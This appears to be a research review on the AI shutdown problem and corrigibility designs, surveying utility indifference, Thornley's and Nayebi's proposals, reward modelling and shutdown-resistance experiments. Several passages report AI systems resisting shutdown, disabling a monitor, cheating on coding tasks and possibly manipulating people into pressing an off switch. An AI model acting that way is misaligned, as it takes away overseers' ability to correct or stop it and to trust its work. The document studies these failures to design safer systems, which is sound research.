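A robot that defers to Ann because it is uncertain stops deferring once it is confident enough, even if what it believes is false. Other designs are meant to make a machine accept shutdown however sure it is of its objective. If one of them works, uncertainty isn't necessary for accepting shutdown, though a designer might still want it for other reasons.

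Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such a design should achieve. They start with an ordinary utility function, which may contain mistakes, and look for a way to modify it so that the agent:

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
2. doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button;
3. doesn't press the button itself or get people to press it;
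4. creates other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues the original utility function.

They doubted that uncertainty about the objective would be enough to make an agent accept shutdown. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by switching it off.

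### Paying the agent the same either way

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's alternative, utility indifference, is to give the AI nothing to gain by interfering.

Soares and colleagues study this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its original utility if the button isn't pressed, and a fixed utility c for shutting down if it is.

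The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the size of c. The coffee robot from the opening example has a 5 per cent chance of being switched off. If disabling the switch now takes a detour that lowers the value of the coffee from 1 to 0.99, the robot disables it when c is below 0.8, because leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95 + 0.05c. If c is 2, the robot would rather be off than deliver coffee, and it has a reason to provoke Ann into pressing the switch. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might harm people on purpose to make them press it.

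For this model, they set c to the most that the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 1 for the coffee robot. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1 however likely Ann is to press it, while disabling it is worth only 0.99. A small error in c has a limited effect. At c = 0.9, for example, the robot would accept a loss of at most 0.005 to disable the switch.

However, an indifferent robot has no reason to look after its switch. If the switch broke and repairing it took any effort, the robot would leave it broken. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the more demanding goal of an agent that *wants* to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

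An indifferent robot also does not prepare to be switched off. Its reward for shutting down is the same whatever state it leaves things in, so it plans as if Ann will never press the switch. It might take the coffee machine apart for cleaning even if she is almost certain to switch the robot off halfway through. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all five requirements.

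*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving a machine the goal of being shut down. If such a machine worked out how to escape people's control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, so the goal would act as a tripwire. The machine might manipulate or threaten people into switching it off, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

### No preference between trajectories of different lengths

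*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that the difficulty extends beyond one way of combining utility functions to any agent that meets some innocuous-seeming conditions, such as having transitive preferences, planning ahead, and not caring in itself whether it has tampered with the button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. Thornley adds that patience makes this worse, because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

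This leaves room for an agent that has no preference in either direction. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the *same length*, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers a long trajectory with 11 coins to an equally long one with 10, but it has no preference between either of them and a short trajectory with 1 coin.

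An agent that lacks a preference between short and long runs can still care about doing well within each. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the short run and each of the long ones would also have to be indifferent between 10 and 11 coins, and would be useless.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind. The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The researchers measured two things:

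- **Neutrality** is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible length of run.
- **Usefulness** compares the coins the agent collects in a run of a given length with the most it could have expected to collect in that time, and averages this over the lengths.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness ignores lost performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent averages 5.5 coins, while an agent that always delays its shutdown gets 10. Both have perfect usefulness under the definition. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Thorstad calls this lost performance a *safety tax*. He compares the agent's reasoning to that of someone who says he'll be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes,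 whether or not he goes to jail.

In the coin example, the agent gets the extra coins by delaying its shutdown, so the designers wanted it to give some of them up. The objection is more serious when running longer doesn't involve resisting people. For example, a cleaning robot should recharge its battery if it would otherwise stop halfway through Ann's flat.

The design also has a safety weakness. A neutral agent on these grids presses the delay button about half the time. It has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, but it may avoid shutdown by chance if doing so requires no sacrifice. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the further problem that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

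### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't try to balance the task against the switch. The agent has five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
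3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. **The task:** its ordinary utility, which must lie between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. If B is 10 and any irreversible action gets the full low-impact penalty, weights of 45, 30, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The agent loses 2 × 45 = 90 points by acting without approval and could gain at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 2 × 10 = 85 from truthfulness, low impact and the task.

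Nayebi proves that in a one-decision game, the best policy is to always wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible actions, and then to do the task as well as possible within those limits. The result holds however often the human errs and whatever she knows, because the agent earns points for waiting regardless of what she decides. It therefore avoids both the error-rate limit and the problem of private information in the games that Garber and colleagues studied. If a designer must learn the scores from data, the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the error in those scores.

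Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a perfectly obedient agent can still do harm. To guarantee that people aren't worse off on average, he assumes that the human stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It requires the margin that protects low impact, which is less than α₄, to be greater than

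2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ),

where the α's are the five weights and γ is the discount factor. The other conditions make the sum in brackets greater than 4.5α₄, so γ has to be below 0.1. An agent that meets this condition gives a reward one step away less than a tenth of the weight of an immediate one, and so can hardly plan ahead.

Attackers might also rewrite the agent. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. Someone could build an agent that violates them only if a certain computer program halts, and no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

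A more practical objection is that the truthfulness score covers only whether each sentence is true. If the task score is faulty, the agent still gains when Ann approves a bad plan, so it could choose true sentences that make the plan look good. Soares and colleagues had already criticised adding penalties for deception to an agent that would otherwise benefit from deceiving people, because the agent would then search for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

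### Rewarding actions as if nobody could interrupt

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, shows how to modify almost any goal so that a robot pursuing it accepts shutdown and other changes. The method first gives the robot a way to refuse shutdown requests without penalty. It then scores each action by how well the action would serve the original goal if the robot refused any request. The robot immediately gets this score as its reward, plus a small bonus δ if it *accepts* requests.

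The table applies this to the coffee robot.

| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight for the coffee, refuses shutdown | 1 | 1 |
| Goes straight for the coffee, accepts shutdown | 0.95 | 1 + δ |
| Disables the switch first, refuses shutdown | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the switch first, accepts shutdown | 0.99 | 0.99 + δ |

The robot's best option is now to go straight for the coffee and accept shutdown. It gains nothing by staying on to earn later rewards, because each action's reward already includes its long-term value.

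Hudson proves that a robot with the new goal accepts changes to that goal and, until someone requests one, performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own preservation. The claim about performance also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the robot has. Designers also have to make sure that every way of blocking requests, other than refusing them, carries at least a small penalty.

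Hudson tested the idea on a grid where the agent had to accept shutdown signals from an authorised source and disable those from an unauthorised one. The agent with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained with several standard methods almost never did.

In another experiment, three language models worked on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of the goal, but it does not show that training would instil that goal.

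The models with the transformed goal still cheated on about 92 per cent of the tasks. They stopped resisting shutdown but were no better at doing what the programmers wanted, so someone still had to notice the cheating and stop them. Hudson acknowledges that such an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone requests a change, or could accidentally block requests. And because its rewards are calculated as if nobody will interrupt it, it has the same reason as the indifferent robot to start a job that would be harmful to leave half-finished.

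### Combining uncertainty with a strict ranking

Benavoli and colleagues argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that a safe assistant needs three features. The first is uncertainty, because in their model, as before, a robot that has no uncertainty never does best by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues argue for *incomplete preferences*, which allow two options to be incomparable, by showing what happens without them. Suppose Ann repeatedly has to choose between options that favour her career and options that favour her family. If she can't say that two options are incomparable, she may weigh career and family slightly differently each time and sometimes reverse her choice. A robot that assumes she has a single scale will interpret the reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain about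 that scale, it will stop deferring to her even though she has done nothing irrational. They point out that developers often train language models on judgements from people who had to pick one of two answers.

The third feature is a utility in which one value outranks any amount of another. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 15 for obeying a shutdown order, and each task it would have to abandon is worth 10. It obeys if it has one task left, but not if it has two. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks it takes to make the robot disobey. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because adding 2 or 8 to infinity gives the same result, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

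Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* utility, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that this satisfies their requirements for shutdown. Nayebi's weights have a similar effect, but only because he limits the value of the task.

They acknowledge that strict rankings work badly for vaguer rules. If "do not kill" ranked first, a robot could never drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. An order to shut down is clearer, and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

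The ranking works even in a version of the game where the robot can't defer, and it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the task. The results therefore imply that a robot can accept shutdown without being uncertain about its objective. Uncertainty instead gives the robot a reason to consult Ann before she has told it to stop. The proof also assumes that a shutdown order always expresses what the human wants, so her mistakes can affect only the task. This is a convenient way to guarantee obedience, but it rules out mistaken shutdown orders.

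### A narrower version of the problem

Thorstad thinks many arguments make the shutdown problem look harder than it needs to be. Arguments about existential risk, he says, require only that an agent shut down on request, and not try to prevent the request, *when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe*. In other situations, resisting shutdown might be harmless or even desirable. He also drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, since it may be good for the agent to encourage people to stop it when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

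He adds that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request might likewise change an agent's choice, for one of two reasons. The request could be evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Suppose an urgent request convinces a robot that its plan, otherwise worth 10, has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000. The plan is then worth about −90, so the robot stops. Alternatively, the agent could care about not disobeying people, which requires no uncertainty about what they want.

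Both routes depend on the agent having some concern for people. Thorstad replies that anyone who uses Thornley's theorem to argue for existential risk must defend the opposite assumption. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims that catastrophe is likely, but not of a designer, because an off switch is most valuable when the agent's concern for people turns out to be missing or mistaken.

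### A confident robot and a mistaken order

To compare the designs, suppose a robot is about to book a room for Ann. It thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the room is worth 10 to her and a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −10. It also knows that 2 per cent of her decisions are wrong, whatever the stakes. Ann mistakes the hotel for another one and wants the robot to shut down. The room is in fact worth 10 to her, and shutting down is worth 0.

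| Design | What the robot does | Cost to Ann of her mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain objective | Books without waiting, because it defers only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time | 0 |
| Utility indifference | Shuts down | 10 |
| Thornley's proposal | Doesn't pay to avoid shutdown, but may avoid it by chance if that is free | 10 if it shuts down |
| Nayebi's ranking | Asks first, then shuts down | 10, plus the burden of approving everything else it does |
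| Corrigibility transformation | Shuts down if the order comes from an authorised source | 10 |
| Lexicographic utility | Shuts down | 10 |

Thorstad's narrower problem allows either response, since no catastrophe is at stake.

The uncertain-objective robot does best here because Ann is wrong and the robot is right. Over many bookings, the result depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs are. If 1 per cent of such rooms are bad, a robot that always lets Ann stop it earns her 9.7 per booking on average, and one that never does earns 9.8. If 10 per cent are bad, the averages are 8.8 and 8. Obedience is better whenever the robot's proposals are bad more often than Ann's decisions are wrong. A designer who isn't sure that the robot's confidence is justified might well give up 0.1 per booking to avoid the risk of losing 0.8.

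But obedience alone doesn't improve the robot's next proposal. If Ann had been right about the hotel, a robot that treated her order only as a command could suggest the same room the next day, and she would have to stop it again. A robot that also treated the order as evidence would become less confident that she likes the hotel. Designers could combine obedience with learning by giving shutdown orders strict priority and letting the robot learn about everything else. Benavoli and colleagues propose this, but leave open how to build such a system.

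## Uncertain objectives in working systems

To follow the rules of the off-switch game, a robot would need a probability distribution over what Ann wants and a way to update it from what she does. Few working systems have either explicitly. Developers train most chat assistants by collecting many people's judgements, turning them into a single score and optimising it.

### Training from human feedback

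According to *AssistanceZero*, developers usually train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to make it produce answers that people prefer.

In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives each answer a score r. The standard formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

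1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This treats annotators like the noisily rational human in the off-switch game, with β = 1. If they choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's score should be about 1 higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Two reward models can fit the annotators' choices equally well and still score an unusual answer differently. Developers normally keep one, and the assistant optimises it as if it were correct. Averaging several models would make little difference, because an assistant that can learn nothing more about its objective acts as if the average were correct. RLHF is therefore close to the standard fixed-objective model, although people supply the objective through comparisons instead of writing it down.

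A deployed chat model still receives information about preferences. If Ann says she wants shorter answers, the next answer gets shorter, even though nobody has changed the reward model. By Russell's criterion, this flow of information while the system runs puts a chat model partly outside the standard model.

However, RLHF gives the assistant little reason to seek this information. *AssistanceZero* points out that annotators compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. Suppose Ann asks for a summary of a contract and is equally likely to want the legal risks or the payment dates. The right summary is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2, so a guess is worth 6 on average. A question alone might score 3, but a question followed by the right summary would be worth 9, after subtracting 1 for the delay. Training therefore favours the question only if it scores whole conversations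 rather than single messages.

Annotators can also give high ratings to wrong answers that look convincing. The assistant is then rewarded for misleading people, which wouldn't happen if its reward depended on what they really wanted.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, an early way to keep some uncertainty about the objective. A designer writes a reward function by hand, and the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer intended, much as it might treat Ann's walk to the coffee tin as evidence about what she wants to drink.

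The method assumes that the designer chose a function that worked well in some test environment. Let w be the intended reward function and w̃ the written one. The robot supposes that

P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(V(w̃, w) / β),

where V(w̃, w) measures how good the behaviour produced by w̃ in the test environment is according to w, and β measures how error-prone the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. If the test environment had no lava in it, the intended value of lava couldn't have affected how well the written function did there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from that function and keeps its prior.

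Suppose a designer never tested a garden robot near a pond. Crossing the pond rather than going around it would save time worth 3, but the robot thinks the crossing is also equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 to the owner. Crossing is worth 3 on average and going around is worth 0, so a robot that maximised expected utility would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the plan with the best worst case. Such a robot would go around, because crossing might be worth −2. If the robot could ask the owner first, it would cross only when crossing was worth 8, and would expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Asking would therefore be better than either plan if the question took away less than 1 in value.

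### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Researchers have applied similar caution to learned rewards. They train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and take disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. A Bayesian reward model serves the same purpose by keeping a probability distribution over its own parameters. Suppose four reward models score two answers as follows:

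| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Unusual | −1, 10, 11, 12 | 8 | −1 | 2.8 |

An assistant that maximises the average score chooses the unusual answer, whereas one that maximises the lowest score, or is penalised for disagreement among the scores, chooses the ordinary one.

Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that both kinds of caution reduced *overoptimisation*, in which the assistant's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Sometimes all the models mistakenly gave a bad answer a high score, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error.

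These penalties also have a limited effect on deference. The average minus the standard deviation is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, so an assistant that maximises it has a known, though more cautious, objective. It has no reason to consult Ann unless the designer also lets it ask her when the models disagree.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant that plans around its uncertainty about a person's goal. It helps someone build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

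The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten types of block, including air. Placing or removing a block correctly earns both players 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses them 1. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure that a brick belongs in an empty position, placing it earns an expected 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If it is only 40 per cent sure, the expected result is a loss of 0.2 points, so it should do something safer, such as digging out the foundation.

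The researchers held a model of the human fixed and first tried training the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version built none of the house, and the best variant built about 7 per cent. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

Some variants rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

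Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules, but a building assistant knows neither the goal nor what the human will do next. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to provide:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
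- a prediction of the human's next action;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- suggestions for which actions to consider.

At each simulated step, the algorithm chooses an action for the assistant and samples one for the human. It then updates its beliefs about the house and averages the reward over those beliefs. Because the beliefs change as the simulated human acts, the algorithm can in principle find that the assistant should wait for the human to start a wall before helping with it.

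The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models. Two models that only maximised reward built at least 96 per cent of the house in five minutes, whereas real people built 42 per cent. Models that imitated the recorded actions predicted people's choices much better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which built 44 per cent in that time.

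They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like commercial assistants. One predicted the human's next actions and took them itself when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives the results with the simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
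|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed them. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it could break others that were wrong for the same reason.

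This is good evidence that a machine can treat correction as information about a goal in a fairly complex task, but weaker evidence about safety. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was probably about right. The human also had no off switch. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because annotators would find it hard to judge a single step such as moving left.

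They suggest applying the method to chat assistants by treating messages as actions. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated person, because the judge would see the task description. But the judge would still have to be reliable, since the assistant could gain by exploiting its mistakes.

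### Learning to assist over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding the best policy. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published learning algorithms with such guarantees for a simpler game that a human and an assistant play over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, then the assistant responds. Unlike the robot in the original assistance game, this assistant sees the shared reward after each round.

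Even a small game of this kind has a huge number of possible policies. Suppose Ann has ten possible moods and five gestures, and the robot can cook fifty meals. There are 5¹⁰ ways to match a gesture to each mood and 50⁵ ways to match a meal to each gesture, which makes about 3 × 10¹⁵ pairs of policies. The algorithms use diminishing returns to avoid checking them all. The more moods the robot's meals already suit, the less another meal can add.

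The algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average shortfall per round over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so playing 16 times as many rounds halves it. If the human and the assistant agree on a code before they start, the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so playing 16 times as many rounds cuts it to a quarter.

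Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent in every game of this kind unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. If Ann's gestures serve only as signals, the robot has to choose the five meals that together suit as many of her moods as possible. This is the *maximum coverage problem*, for which guaranteeing a better approximation is NP-hard. The result concerns the worst case, so particular games could be much easier.

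The guarantee also assumes that the human follows her half of the method, in which she changes her policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. Real people won't do this deliberately. The human's preferences can vary between rounds, but they can't depend on what happened earlier in the game.

Learning can fail if an adversary chooses each preference after seeing the previous rounds. With two signals and three possible preferences, the adversary can keep the pair's expected success rate at or below one half, while a fixed code chosen in hindsight would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. A person isn't an adversary, but the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the person wants, such as the robot that encourages Ann to prefer coffee.

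### Whether language models ask

If a language model were unsure what someone wanted, it could ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested how often ten models do this on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. Given the questions alone, the models nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

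Many models also misclassified clear questions, so some of the apparent recognition may have been a tendency to call everything ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers more than expressions of doubt. This fits the contract example, but they did not test it. They used models that were old by 2026, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models ask more questions, though often not about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of users with different personas. Users left out requirements mostly in tasks that involved finding information. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model in more than 5 per cent.

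Across models and tasks, only 24 per cent of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Many of these questions were probably not worth the interruption, since the answers were unlikely to change what the agent did.

Asking about the right thing did not always help either. On information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases and eventually met it in 10 of them. Given the tasks' original wording, agents met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time. Across runs of the same task, those with a question went better than those without for four models and worse for five.

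Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests coding and database agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that becomes apparent only as the agents work. When the agents had to decide whether to ask for help, even the leading models achieved only a fraction of their performance with full information. Some failed to detect the problem, and others detected their uncertainty but still made mistakes.

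Training can improve how models ask for help. The researchers rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for asking well, and it became better at both seeking help and completing tasks. The improvement carried over between coding and database work. Models can therefore learn when to ask, but they could learn this from such rewards without representing different possible objectives.

The same is true of an experiment by Overman and Bayati, who trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and the other as its supervisor. The tasks had incomplete instructions that could lead to harm, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to hand over decisions at risky points, the supervisor learned to step in there, and safety violations fell. But the agent had no prior over the supervisor's preferences and learned from experience when handing over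 led to higher rewards.

### Shutdown tests

In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing to the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

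Instructions strongly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent once the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The models complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

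Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task in which no significant harm was at stake. He also notes that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, since simple instructions nearly eliminated resistance in the other two models.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested a wider range of situations. They inserted shutdown requests into records of software work, some from standard benchmarks and others from real developers' conversations, and asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the overall rates of non-compliance were 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent in the three collections of tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any collection.

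In a smaller set of runs on the same benchmark, in which agents had no way to check requests, Qwen's rate was 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's was 23.0 per cent, up from zero. Obeying more often was not always better. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in the data agents were reading, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 of these, while Qwen stopped for none.

In these tests, the researchers didn't measure whether the models assigned probabilities to different things the user might want, and they didn't vary how much doubt the models had about what the user wanted. Whether a model resisted or complied therefore isn't evidence of how certain it was about its objective.

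The tests show that some models will carry on with an assigned task after a request to stop, as the coffee example would suggest. Depending on the collection, 12 to 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses in *ShutdownMod* gave the task's priority as the reason. These stated reasons may not be the real causes. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only goals given to the models in context, so the results may not apply to goals acquired in training. They did not test whether models would try to prevent someone from making a request to stop.

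The effect of checking requests fits the off-switch game, in which a robot has more reason to defer when the signal it receives is more reliable, but it also fits a model that simply obeys authorised people. The results after successful checks are also hard to interpret. In the developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the request was genuine. Some agents wanted to submit work that was nearly finished. They may have put the task first, or they may have thought the operator didn't know how little was left to do. In the second case, an agent that could tell the operator would have no need to disobey.

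A direct test would vary how much a model knows about what the user wants and how often the person requesting shutdown has been wrong before, while keeping the shutdown request and the instructions about it the same. A model that reasoned like the robot in the off-switch game should defer more when it is more uncertain whether its action is good, and less when the person has made more mistakes. A model that ranked authorised shutdown requests above everything else would comply equally often in every case.
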